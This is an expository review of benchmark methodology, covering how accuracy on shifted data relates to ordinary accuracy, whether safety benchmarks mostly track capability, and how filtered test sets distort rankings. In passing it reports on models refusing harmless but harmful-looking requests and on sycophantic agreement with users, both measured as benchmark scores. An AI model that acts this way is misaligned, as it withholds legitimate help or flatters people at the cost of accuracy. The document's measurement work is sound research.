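Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined Camelyon17 more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They retrained each network's last layer ten times from new random starting values and recorded the results after each of ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They trained 24,000 more with a method that encourages classifiers to rely on different features of an image.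 Within most of the ten networks, classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. This trend was faint among the first 1,000 classifiers, whose accuracy varied little, but obvious once the 24,000 more diverse ones were included. In some cases, shifted accuracy first rose with ordinary accuracy and then fell.

Such a decline can arise when a classifier learns a shortcut. Suppose most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, but the new photographs show the opposite. A classifier that relies more on the background will do better on photographs like the training ones and worse on the new ones. Teney and colleagues proved that the same trade-off can occur in a simple linear model.

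Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse relationships between ordinary and shifted accuracy because of the models they chose. A large study by Wenzel and colleagues found no inverse relationships, and on some datasets its models formed a vertical line when plotted, with nearly equal ordinary accuracy but very different shifted accuracy. Teney and colleagues reproduced this line from their own results by keeping only the ordinary classifiers that had trained for all ten passes and plotting those from all ten networks together. The first step removed most of the variation in ordinary accuracy, and the second added large differences between networks. Because they took both steps at once, their plot does not show how much each contributed.

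Researchers commonly make a similar selection on purpose by discarding every model whose ordinary accuracy is below the best. Teney and colleagues criticise a comparison of image-recognition networks that did this and concluded that newer architectures beat special methods for handling shifted data. If one of those methods improved shifted accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy, the selection would have removed its best models before the comparison. In another study they criticise, every method scored 98–99% on ordinary data, and the researchers reported no correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy. With so little variation in ordinary accuracy, the researchers could hardly have found one. Selection of this kind weakens the correlation, and when a relationship first rises and then falls, it also hides the shape of the curve, because the remaining models come from only one part of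 it.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Miller and colleagues had already named Camelyon17 as an exception. Teney and colleagues found inverse relationships to varying degrees in four of five further datasets, but researchers already used these datasets to study shifts, and they concede that it is hard to estimate how common such cases are. Methods that use extra knowledge of the task have exceeded Teney and colleagues' best results on both kinds of accuracy on Camelyon17, so the trade-off is not inevitable even there. Many of Teney and colleagues' classifiers came from a method designed to produce unusual models, so the inverse relationship describes the models a developer could train, which are the relevant ones for a developer looking for the model that works best in a new hospital. The straight line describes the models developers usually train.

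Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can be enough to make the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data negative. A model that memorises the wrong labels has to use the irrelevant features, which can then cause errors on shifted data.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) planted three kinds of shortcut in three text datasets and compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, a method designed to make models ignore clues that work in only some of the training data. Ordinary training had the higher ordinary accuracy in all nine combinations, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. When the researchers reversed the shortcuts in the test data, invariant risk minimisation had the higher accuracy in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. A study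 that kept only the method with the best ordinary accuracy would have discarded the one that did better on the reversed data every time. However, the researchers built the reversals deliberately, so the results show how much such a rule can reduce accuracy but not how often it does.

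## Correlations between safety benchmarks and capability

When accuracy on shifted data rises with ordinary accuracy, developers gain some reliability just by building better models. Researchers want to know which safety properties improve in the same way, both to decide what to work on and to judge developers' claims. A company that reports a higher truthfulness score may have made its model more honest, or only more knowledgeable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues compared dozens of safety measures with general capability and concluded that around half of the benchmarks correlate strongly with it.

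### How the study worked

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models and, in a separate analysis, 27 base models. A base model is trained only to continue text, and developers train it further to make a chat model that follows instructions. All the models were open, meaning anyone could download them. Closed models were harder to include because many of the tests require the probability that a model assigns to each possible answer. The chat models ranged in capability score from Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, up to Mixtral 8x22B.

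Each model's capability score combines its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, reasoning and mathematics. The results on each benchmark were rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the capability score is the model's score on their first principal component. This component accounted for 70.8% of the variance among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models.

They then arranged the safety scores so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated Spearman's ρ between each safety benchmark and the capability score. They call this the capabilities correlation and report it as a percentage, so 62% means a ρ of 0.62. They also correlated the safety scores with training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models.

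For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average among the chat models. They treated correlations below 40% as low. This cutoff is close to the minimum detectable with 26 models, since a correlation across 26 independent cases must exceed about 39% to be distinguishable from chance. The actual minimum is higher because eight of the 26 chat models were Qwen1.5 models of different sizes, and so were not independent.

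The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answers questions about long texts correctly | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral judgements | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | rejects common misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| MT-Bench | converses well | 78.7% | 64.2% |
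| GPQA | answers difficult science questions | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | wins people's votes | 62.1% | – |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% | 14.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | does not prefer stereotyped sentences | 28.5% | −31.6% |
| HarmBench, computed attack strings | resists the attacks | −28.4% | −61.5% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | resists the attacks | −31.4% | −79.2% |
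| HarmBench, jailbreaks by another model | resists the attacks | −42.8% | −78.7% |
| Sycophancy | does not repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| WMDP, chemistry | lacks knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81.1% | −90.8% |
| WMDP, biology | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −92.5% |

Ren and colleagues included QuALITY and GPQA, which look like plain tests of skill, because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

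A negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on safety. Sycophancy and dangerous knowledge both increased with capability, so nobody could present a gain in capability as progress on those benchmarks.

Ren and colleagues say that their results are generally similar for base models. That is true of QuALITY and sycophancy but not of jailbreaks, where the correlation for human-written prompts was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models, or of CrowS-Pairs, where the sign changed. The range of capability probably does not explain these differences, because most of the chat models were further-trained versions of the base models. A more likely reason is that base models have not been trained to refuse, so the weak ones resist jailbreaks mainly because they cannot produce the requested content. Chat training adds refusals, and developers differ in how strict they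 make them.

### From correlation to safetywashing

The argument that links these correlations to safetywashing has three steps:

1. Across models, scores on the safety benchmark rise with capability.
2. The benchmark therefore mostly measures capability.
3. A higher score on it is therefore not progress on safety.

The first step is an observation. It is secure within this sample for the highest correlations, but less secure for Chatbot Arena. Ren and colleagues left out the chat models that were not on the site, but even with all 26 included, the 95% interval around the 62% correlation would run from about 31% to 81%, which includes the 40% threshold.

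A correlation between a safety benchmark and capability is the strongest evidence that the benchmark measures capability when the scoring rule itself explains the correlation. Ren and colleagues give an example from calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes. This score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Among chat models answering MMLU questions, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score (reversed so that higher is better) but only 20.1% for calibration error alone. For image classifiers, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. Anyone who compares different models by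 Brier score is therefore mostly comparing their accuracy.

BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, contains both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. The text of an ambiguous question doesn't give enough information to answer it, so the correct response is that the answer can't be determined. Scores on the unambiguous questions had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities, while scores on the ambiguous ones had a correlation of −37.3%. The unambiguous questions were intended as a comparison, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported scores on them as a safety result.

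Desai and colleagues found the same problem in newer data. The average absolute correlation of BBQ accuracy, averaged over both kinds of question, was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). They also list BBQ accuracy as the only bias benchmark used for the releases of GPT-5 in 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2026, so this route to safetywashing exists in practice.

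For other benchmarks, the correlation depends on a debatable scoring choice. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version had a capabilities correlation of 81.2% among chat models. When the models wrote their own answers, the correlation was 32.8% if a judge marked only whether the answers were true, and 72.9% if they also had to be informative. "I have no comment" is true but uninformative, so the correlation depends partly on whether declining to answer counts as truthful.

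### Common causes

Two scores can rise together without measuring the same thing, because a third factor, such as training compute, may raise both. ETHICS, TruthfulQA, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena all correlated with compute about as strongly as with capability. TruthfulQA's correlation was 83.1% with compute and 81.2% with capability. Capability and compute correlated at 96.5% among the base models. If they correlated at 90% among the chat models, TruthfulQA and capability would correlate at only about 26% among chat models trained with equal compute.

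Capability is still relevant, because extra compute presumably makes a model more truthful partly by giving it more knowledge. But the same correlations would appear if developers with more compute also spent more on human feedback or on checking their training data, and a correlation across models cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Test format is another possible common cause. Desai and colleagues predicted how strongly pairs of benchmarks would correlate using both their format and their subject. They divided formats into multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference exactly, and free answers that another language model judges. Sharing a format predicted a higher correlation (coefficient 0.275) than sharing a subject did (0.138). One multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more similarly to other multiple-choice tests than to the other refusal tests.

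Answer format may have contributed to the pattern that Ren and colleagues found. ETHICS, QuALITY, GPQA, WMDP and their version of TruthfulQA all use fixed answers, as do many of their capability benchmarks, and all five have strong positive or negative correlations with capability. The jailbreak tests are scored on free-text responses and have weaker correlations. But MT-Bench is also scored on free-text responses and its correlation was 78.7%, so format cannot be the whole explanation.

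### When measuring capability still measures safety

A higher score on a benchmark that mostly measures capability can still be progress on safety, so the direction of the benchmark's correlation with capability matters as much as its size. WMDP is almost purely a test of knowledge with the scoring reversed, yet Ren and colleagues consider such benchmarks useful because a developer has to remove or suppress dangerous knowledge to improve the score.

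An improvement in safety can be real even if the benchmark that measures it correlates positively with capability. If better reasoning makes a model less likely to give a patient the wrong dose of a drug, the patient is safer. Ren and colleagues accept this. They write that when a benchmark captures a desired safety property and correlates highly with capability, the property will probably improve in more capable models, so safety researchers may do better to work on something else.

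This argument about where to spend effort is more convincing than the claim that such benchmarks do not measure safety. adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) make it directly in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the paper. They say that some safety properties are tied to capability and others are not, and that safety researchers should work on the less correlated ones and leave the rest to capabilities researchers. The advice assumes that capabilities researchers will improve the correlated properties far enough and soon enough. A correlation can't show whether they will, because it measures only how consistently two scores rise together.

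A correlation across 26 models also does not show what would happen if a developer trained a single model to be more truthful. Its TruthfulQA score might rise a lot without any change in capability, and the correlation would not have predicted this if nobody had trained the models in the sample that way. Ren and colleagues note that researchers can avoid the problem by comparing safety methods on the same model, as is usual in tests of whether a model can recognise unfamiliar inputs, but doubt that such habits last once a benchmark becomes popular. Early research on image corruption used measures that controlled for capability, and later work moved away from them.

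A high correlation may even result from successful safety work. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper and posts as adamk, said in a forum reply that safety methods should try to tie more safety properties to capability, ideally all of them. The paper similarly proposes judging a safety technique partly by whether it makes safety improve with scale. If every developer adopted a technique that did this, the benchmark's capabilities correlation would rise. A reader applying the 40% line would then conclude that the benchmark had become a poor measure of safety, even though the correlation had risen because models had become safer.

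### Correlation and slope

In a diagram of their method, Ren and colleagues say that a benchmark lends itself to safetywashing when both its correlation with capability and its slope are high. Commenting on the post by adamk and colleagues, nostalgebraist asked what the slope adds, since it is related to the correlation. adamk replied that he and his colleagues had used correlations mainly to have one standard measure across benchmarks. He agreed that the point about slope is easier to explain in terms of how much the scores vary.

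For example, suppose two safety benchmarks each correlate at 0.80 with capability. From the weakest model to the strongest, scores rise from 40 to 80 on one benchmark and from 60 to 64 on the other. A safety method that adds five points would be hard to notice on the first, where a moderately more capable model gains as much. On the second, five points is more than the whole difference between the weakest and strongest models, so better capability could not easily explain the gain. Khoja thought low variation usually leaves room for safety methods to raise scores beyond what capability explains, but scores may also vary little because a benchmark is insensitive, in which case a safety method would not raise them either.

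Direct selection on capability also leaves slopes unchanged on average, but the capability score makes this advantage hard to use. Ren and colleagues rescaled each benchmark to the spread of their own sample, so one point of capability represents a different amount in another sample. When they added GPT-4o to the chat models, they recalculated every model's score, using ten capability benchmarks instead of twelve. Comparing slopes with those from later studies would require a fixed scale, such as points of truthfulness per point on a named test.

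### The same benchmarks over a narrower range

The capability scores in the appendix of *Safetywashing* can be used to estimate the effect of a narrower sample. The scores of the 26 chat models range from −7.56 to 4.85, with a sample standard deviation of 3.03. The half-billion-parameter Qwen model alone accounts for a quarter of the variance. The standard deviation is 1.43 among the 13 most capable models (*u* = 0.47) and 0.82 among the top five (*u* = 0.27).

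The table shows what the formula for direct selection predicts from the published correlations.

| Benchmark | All 26 models | Top 13 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 89% | 67% | 46% |
| ETHICS | 82% | 56% | 36% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 81% | 55% | 35% |
| MT-Bench | 79% | 52% | 33% |
| GPQA | 78% | 50% | 32% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62% | 35% | 21% |
| Sycophancy | −67% | −39% | −24% |
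| WMDP, biology | −88% | −65% | −44% |

If the study had used only the better half of the models, Chatbot Arena's correlation would have fallen below the 40% line. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench would have stayed above 50%, so a moderately narrower range of models would not overturn the main result. With only the top five models, every positively correlated benchmark in the table except QuALITY would have counted as having a low correlation.

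These figures are illustrative, because the formula is for Pearson's *r* and the published correlations are Spearman's. Measuring the spread in ranks instead gives a *u* of 0.51 for the top 13 and 0.21 for the top five, which would put Chatbot Arena at 37% and 16%. The Arena figure also excludes some of the 26 models, so its starting range is uncertain. The formula also assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter. GPQA may well violate this assumption, because its questions are so hard that the weakest models can do little better than guess. Its scores would then rise more steeply among strong models, and the correlation would fall less than the table suggests.

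Narrowing the range of models would also lower the correlations among capability benchmarks. The 12 capability benchmarks correlated at 67.5% with one another on average, and at about 83% with the capability score. From these figures, the formula for indirect selection predicts that two typical capability benchmarks would correlate at only about 30% among the top 13 models and 10% among the top five. Tests of mathematics and common sense would then have a low correlation with each other under the 40% threshold, and a safety benchmark with a correlation of 35% would look unusually close to capability compared with them. A fixed threshold therefore makes sense only for a fixed range of models. It is safer to ask whether a safety benchmark correlates with capability less than ordinary capability benchmarks do in the same sample.

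The relevant column depends on the claim. The full-sample correlation, 81% for TruthfulQA, is the one to use when asking whether a safety problem tends to shrink as models grow from half a billion parameters to over a hundred billion. Explaining why one leading model scores higher than another requires the correlation in the narrow sample. Capability accounts for about 66% of the variance in TruthfulQA ranks in the full sample, but would account for only about 12% among the top five. Most of the difference between two leading models would then come from something else, such as safety training, measurement error or luck. The 81% figure therefore doesn't justify attributing a leading developer's better score to capability alone.

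A developer could also make the reverse error by calculating the correlation among a handful of frontier models, getting 0.35, and announcing that its benchmark is independent of capability. A study would need about 60 independent models to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.35 from zero. There are fewer independent developers of frontier models than that, so a low correlation among the best models is very weak evidence that a benchmark measures something distinct from capability.

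### Khoja's reply about the choice of models

adamk anticipated part of this problem. He wrote that the correlations depend on which capability benchmarks and which models a study uses, and that they do not establish a causal or intrinsic connection. He and his co-authors do not claim that a correlation in one set of models will persist in more capable models or in models trained with new safety techniques. He sees correlations as a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist with scale.

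The reply is in some tension with the question of which problems will persist, because that question concerns models more capable than those in the sample, and the reply disclaims any extrapolation to them. The correlations can still guide research if the same pattern keeps appearing in new models, but researchers have to keep checking that it does. The paper recommends regular reassessment as training techniques change.

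Khoja also thought that the method makes the most sense within one class of models, meaning models made with the same mix of training techniques, or even within one family. The difference between base and chat models on jailbreaks supports this view. Restricting a study to one family need not narrow the range of capability if the family includes many sizes. The eight Qwen1.5 chat models have a standard deviation of 3.32 on the capability score, slightly more than all 26 models together, because they range from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters. The three Llama-2 chat models have a standard deviation of only 1.56. Studying one family also holds much of the training constant, but the correlation would mainly describe the effect of size under one developer's methods.

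The sample also excluded the most capable models of its time. When Ren and colleagues added GPT-4o, they found a clear gap between it and all the open models. Applying their results to the leading closed models of 2024 was therefore already an extrapolation.

### Refusing too little and refusing too much

Later studies cover more models and examine how scores on different safety benchmarks correlate. If capability determined most safety scores, the scores should rise and fall together. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on eight safety benchmarks. They used item response theory to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark. They then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete data, looking for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations.

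A single factor fitted badly and explained 47% of the variance, while three factors explained 77%. The researchers named one of the three "refusal strictness". HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, correlated with them at between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore also tend to refuse more of the harmless ones that look harmful.

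Another factor, which they called truthfulness, was almost unrelated to strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. The last factor, contextual harm, correlated with strictness at 0.65, and one of their methods for choosing the number of factors favoured two rather than three. They acknowledge that they cannot cleanly decide between the two solutions. In either case, one general trait does not explain these eight benchmarks well, which counts against the idea that safety scores as a whole simply measure capability. The analysis derives the factors from the safety scores alone, so it cannot rule out that one of them is largely capability.

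Truthfulness is the most likely candidate. TruthfulQA helps define that factor, and Desai and colleagues follow HELM, an earlier benchmark collection, in classifying TruthfulQA as a test of knowledge rather than safety. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had models write their answers instead of choosing from a list. With written answers, TruthfulQA's correlation with capability ranged from 33% to 73%, depending on the scoring.

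Desai and colleagues also found a trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, but a weaker one, with an average correlation of −0.42 between the two kinds of benchmark across 53 models. They averaged over many pairs of benchmarks, some of which probably measure refusal less precisely than HarmBench and SORRY-Bench do. They also used benchmark scores instead of estimated abilities. When they replaced the language model that judged some of the answers, the correlation became −0.48, so the judge was not the main reason for the trade-off.

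The two studies seem to disagree on whether refusal and over-refusal reflect one trait or two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues place them at opposite ends of one factor. Desai and colleagues tried to predict AI models' answers to individual questions, and found that pairs of refusal and over-refusal benchmarks needed separate traits more than any other kind of pair. The disagreement may be mostly technical. Desai and colleagues' shared-trait model assumes that more of the trait raises scores on both benchmarks, so it cannot represent a trait that raises one and lowers the other unless the researchers first reverse one set of scores.

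The trade-off makes any correlation between overall safety and capability harder to interpret. Suppose that refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones each correlate with capability at only 0.20, and with each other at −0.70. The average of the two scores then correlates with capability at 0.52. Averaging cancels most of the differences in how strict models are, so the average mainly reflects how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and more capable models may well be better at this. Under the 40% threshold, each score would count as distinct from capability, but their average would not. Yet the average is closer to what a developer should want, since a model can get a perfect score on refusal by refusing everything.

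Selection at release would also exaggerate the trade-off if developers released only models whose refusals and helpful answers were together good enough.

### What newer models add

Desai and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison, with results on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They dropped four because the best model barely beat the median one, and four more because the scores depended too much on whether models followed the required answer format. They grouped the remaining 48 by what the benchmarks' creators said they measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias.

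Capability benchmarks correlated with one another whether or not they shared a label. Tests of knowledge correlated with tests of reasoning about as strongly as with other tests of knowledge. The average correlation between safety benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower than between capability benchmarks with the same label. Because a word like "bias" can cover several properties that need not be correlated, Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety tests are bad.

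They report that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior tend to correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmarks, and they see this as support for Ren and colleagues. But the average difference is only 0.04, and their check required only that it be above zero. The result is better evidence that these safety benchmarks have little in common with one another than that capability dominates them.

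Desai and colleagues split their sample by release date to test whether old, weak models had produced the results, with 27 models from before October 2024 and 26 from October 2024 or later.

| Result | All 53 models | Before October 2024 | October 2024 onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between refusal and over-refusal | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |
| Agreement among capability benchmarks minus agreement among safety benchmarks | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
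| Safety benchmarks' correlation with capability minus their correlation with other kinds of safety | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The patterns appear in both halves, so they do not depend on the older models. But the newer half still covers a wide range of capability, with small models such as Falcon3 1B alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results do not show whether the patterns hold among frontier models.

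The trade-off may be weaker among newer models because developers have converged on similar levels of strictness, which would narrow the spread in refusal. If the relationship were the same for older and newer models, halving the spread would be roughly enough to weaken the correlation from −0.51 to −0.30. Developers may also have become better at training models to refuse selectively, which would be a real change in the relationship. With 27 and 26 models, many of them related, the difference could also be chance.

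Even among the ten closed models in the sample, few were their developers' strongest. Six were smaller or faster versions, such as GPT-5 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a larger sample of 192 models, which includes closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but also models as small as one billion parameters. Both studies measured correlations across a much more varied group of models than those at the frontier.

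One result from Desai and colleagues suggests that capability and safety scores may be related differently among frontier models. WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and more capable models usually get more of them right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, and Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so it could get at most 33.4% right. A model guessing among the four options would get about 25%. Claude's score therefore reflects its safeguards far more than its knowledge of biology or chemistry. WMDP was close to a pure test of capability among the open models of 2024, but it would largely test refusal in a sample of frontier models where some refuse such questions and others answer them. No formula for restriction of range could predict its correlation with capability in that sample from the earlier figure.

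## Test sets made of filtered prompts

The choice of prompts can change a comparison as much as the choice of models. A model's benchmark score is its average over all the prompts, so the gap between two models comes only from the prompts that one passes and the other fails. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, model A passes 12 that model B fails, and B passes 5 that A fails. A leads by seven points, however many of the other 83 they both pass. Removing ten of the 12 prompts that only A passes would put B ahead.

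Evaluators filter prompts by difficulty, by topic (including how harmful a request is), or by whether earlier models failed them. Unlike a topic filter, a filter based on past failures depends on models' answers, so it can put particular models at a disadvantage.

### Prompts that every model passes or fails

Evaluators can drop prompts that every model passes, or that every model fails, without affecting any comparison between those models. Suppose every model passes the same 600 prompts in a test of 1,000 and fails the same 100, and two models score 80% and 84%. On the remaining 300 prompts, they score 67% and 80%. The gap grows from 4 points to 13, but the same linear formula rescales every model's score, so the ranking and all correlations with other measures stay the same.

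Item response theory extends this reasoning to prompts that nearly all models pass. In the version with difficulty and discrimination, the information that a prompt provides about a model's ability is

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

where *a* is the prompt's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing it. Adding up the information from all the prompts, and dividing 1 by the square root of the total, gives the standard error of the ability estimate. If *a* is 1, a prompt that the model passes half the time provides 0.25, and one that it passes 95% of the time provides 0.0475. It would take about 526 of the easier prompts to match the precision of 100 of the harder ones.

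A prompt can be informative about a strong model but nearly useless for a weak one, especially if the weak one can guess. On a question with four options, a model with a 30% chance of being right is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The question then provides about 0.01 units of information, compared with 0.21 if the model had the same 30% chance without guessing. A test of only hard questions may therefore separate the best models well but rank the others almost at random.

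Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested 114 models on seven benchmarks with 20,986 items in total. They dropped 1,685 items (8%) because every model that generates text gave the same answer. That answer matched the answer key on most of the dropped items. The rest are worth checking first, because the key may be wrong.

Choosing informative prompts saves less effort than the theory might suggest. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) compared random sampling with several specialised methods of shrinking a benchmark. A small test counted as reliable for a pair of models if it ranked them in the same order as the full test at least 80% of the time. With ten questions, no method was reliable for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Reliable comparisons of close models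 often needed as many as 250 questions, and at that size random sampling did about as well as the specialised methods.

A future model may fail a prompt that all current models pass. Dropping such a prompt makes sense in a test that ranks current models, but not in one that checks whether new models meet a minimum safety standard.

### Prompts that a model has failed before

If a test set keeps only the prompts a model failed, the model will tend to score higher on a rerun, because failures are partly due to bad luck. Suppose model A has a 0.9 chance of passing each of 80% of the prompts and a 0.1 chance of passing each of the other 20%, for an expected score of 74%. An evaluator runs A once and keeps only the prompts it failed, so A's score on them from that run is 0%. On a rerun it would score about 35%, because 31% of the kept prompts are ones it usually passes. If a developer rereleased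 A unchanged under a new name, it would appear to have improved by about 35 points.

An equally able model whose failures are unrelated to A's would still score 74% on the kept prompts. A's rerun score is 39 points lower because the kept prompts overrepresent A's lasting weaknesses. Requiring A to fail a prompt more times before keeping it reduces the effect of luck but overrepresents those weaknesses even more.

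| Rule for keeping a prompt | Share of kept prompts that A usually fails | A's score on a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| A failed at least one of four runs | 42% | 56% |
| A failed its only run | 69% | 35% |
| A failed both of two runs | 95% | 14% |

A second model with the same weaknesses, perhaps from the same family, would also score 35% under the middle rule, even though the evaluator didn't run it when filtering the prompts. A ranking on such a test therefore partly measures how much each model resembles A.

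Faulty prompts accumulate in the same way. If 3% of the candidate prompts have a wrong answer key, and a good model "fails" 95% of these but only 10% of the sound ones, then 23% of the prompts it fails have a wrong key.

### What happened to filtered benchmarks

First scores on a test of this kind are low partly because of how the test is built. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, excluded any question that a leading model answered correctly. According to the University of Sydney (2026), this explains why the first results looked so different from those on other tests.

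Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied how such filtering affects rankings. They filtered four language datasets using each of 18 models. Their algorithm trained simple classifiers on the filtering model's internal representation of each example, then removed the examples that most of the classifiers got right. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%.

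The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filtering model. Phang and colleagues suggest that much of this may be noise, because all the scores lie within about ten points. But when a tested model came from the same pretrained model as the filtering model, it usually fell several places and never rose. Phang and colleagues trained the two copies separately, so bad luck in a single run can't explain this.

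A related method pays people to write examples that fool a particular model. In two rounds of one such dataset, ANLI, that model was RoBERTa-large. When Phang and colleagues trained a new copy of RoBERTa-large on other data, it scored markedly below chance on those rounds, a clear sign that the examples target this model's weaknesses.

Newer benchmarks often use a panel of models instead of one to filter questions. MMLU-Pro, for instance, excludes questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) proves that under such a rule, a model's own vote can never raise its score on the remaining questions, provided the answers counted as votes are also the answers scored. The vote matters only when the rest of the panel is exactly at the threshold, in which case the question is removed if the model answers it correctly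 and kept if it doesn't.

Li estimated the size of this penalty from stored results, using random panels. With eight models on the panel, a member lost 4.07 points on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and 6.48 on MMLU. With 96 models, the penalty on BigCodeBench was only 0.39 points. Li also scored the members on a reworded version of the programming tasks, where their answers had not counted as votes. The penalty there was about a third as large, so most of the original penalty was specific to the answers used as votes, but some of it reflected weaknesses that persisted when the prompts were reworded.

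Models outside the voting panel can lose points too. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, that family's other models scored 0.66 points lower, relative to similar models from other families, than they did with a more varied panel. That difference is too small to matter between models ten points apart, but it could change which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

The questions that MMLU-Pro kept from the original MMLU show how this combines with guessing. Li compared 75 systems on the kept questions and on all the questions, and 261 of the 2,775 pairs changed order. With random subsets of the same size, only 16 to 39 pairs did. Nearly all the extra changes involved weak systems. The 31 outside systems (those unrelated to the panel) that scored below 40% on all the questions scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the kept ones, where guessing gives 25%. Among the 35 systems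 that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is no more than random subsets produce.

Li then added 79 systems built from the panel's models and found 36 reversals too large to attribute to chance. In every reversal, the system that lost its lead descended from Llama-2 models, which had cast four of the eight votes. Shared weaknesses would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove them, because people reviewed MMLU-Pro's questions after the models had voted, and the published data do not separate the two steps.

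Phang and colleagues also found evidence that filtering concentrates doubtful examples. The stronger the model used for filtering, the less human annotators had agreed about the examples that remained. Some of these examples may be hard or ambiguous rather than mislabelled, but a single correct answer is a poor standard for any example on which careful people disagree.

### Humanity's First Exam

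*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied a filter of this kind to questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The team kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants of each question and kept those that at least one of seven models failed.

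Four people also answered each original question, and the researchers discarded 64 groups of questions because fewer than three people got the original right. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251 groups (46%) because of ambiguous wording or images, wrong answer keys, grading problems or variants that changed the task. Filtering by failure without a careful audit may therefore leave many faulty questions in a test. The final test has 136 groups of four questions.

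The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured the chance that a model gets all four questions in a group right on four tries each, and the same five models averaged 85.8%. This stricter measure moves scores away from the ceiling and so spreads the models out. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.4 points on single tries and by 18.7 points on the strict measure. The gap grew about fourfold, but the margins of error roughly tripled, so the strict measure separates the two models only somewhat better.

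Sixteen of the 18 models in the main comparison were released after the researchers had collected the questions, so their own unlucky runs did not affect which questions were kept. Newer Claude and Gemini models could still be at a disadvantage if they inherit weaknesses from older ones, because the test would then contain more questions that target those weaknesses. Google and Anthropic each had three models on the panel of seven and OpenAI had one, and OpenAI's models took three of the top four places. Li's estimate for related models suggests a small effect, although it comes from programming tasks and a different rule. Google's Gemini 4 Neon also came third despite the three Gemini models on the panel.

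Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not estimate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. Suppose the writers had tried ten simple questions for every one they kept. A model that fails 3% of the kept questions and none of the others would fail only 0.3% of all the simple questions tried. The test is better suited to finding which kinds of simple task still cause errors. For example, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

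Filtering also makes it easy to miss a real relationship between how hard questions are for people and how hard they are for models. Kelly and colleagues report that human agreement did not predict model accuracy. Models averaged 89% on questions that all four people had answered correctly and 93% on those that only three had. But the filter left only these two levels of agreement, and the difference between them is largely due to chance. If each person has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, all four will do so 66% of the time and exactly three 29% of the time.

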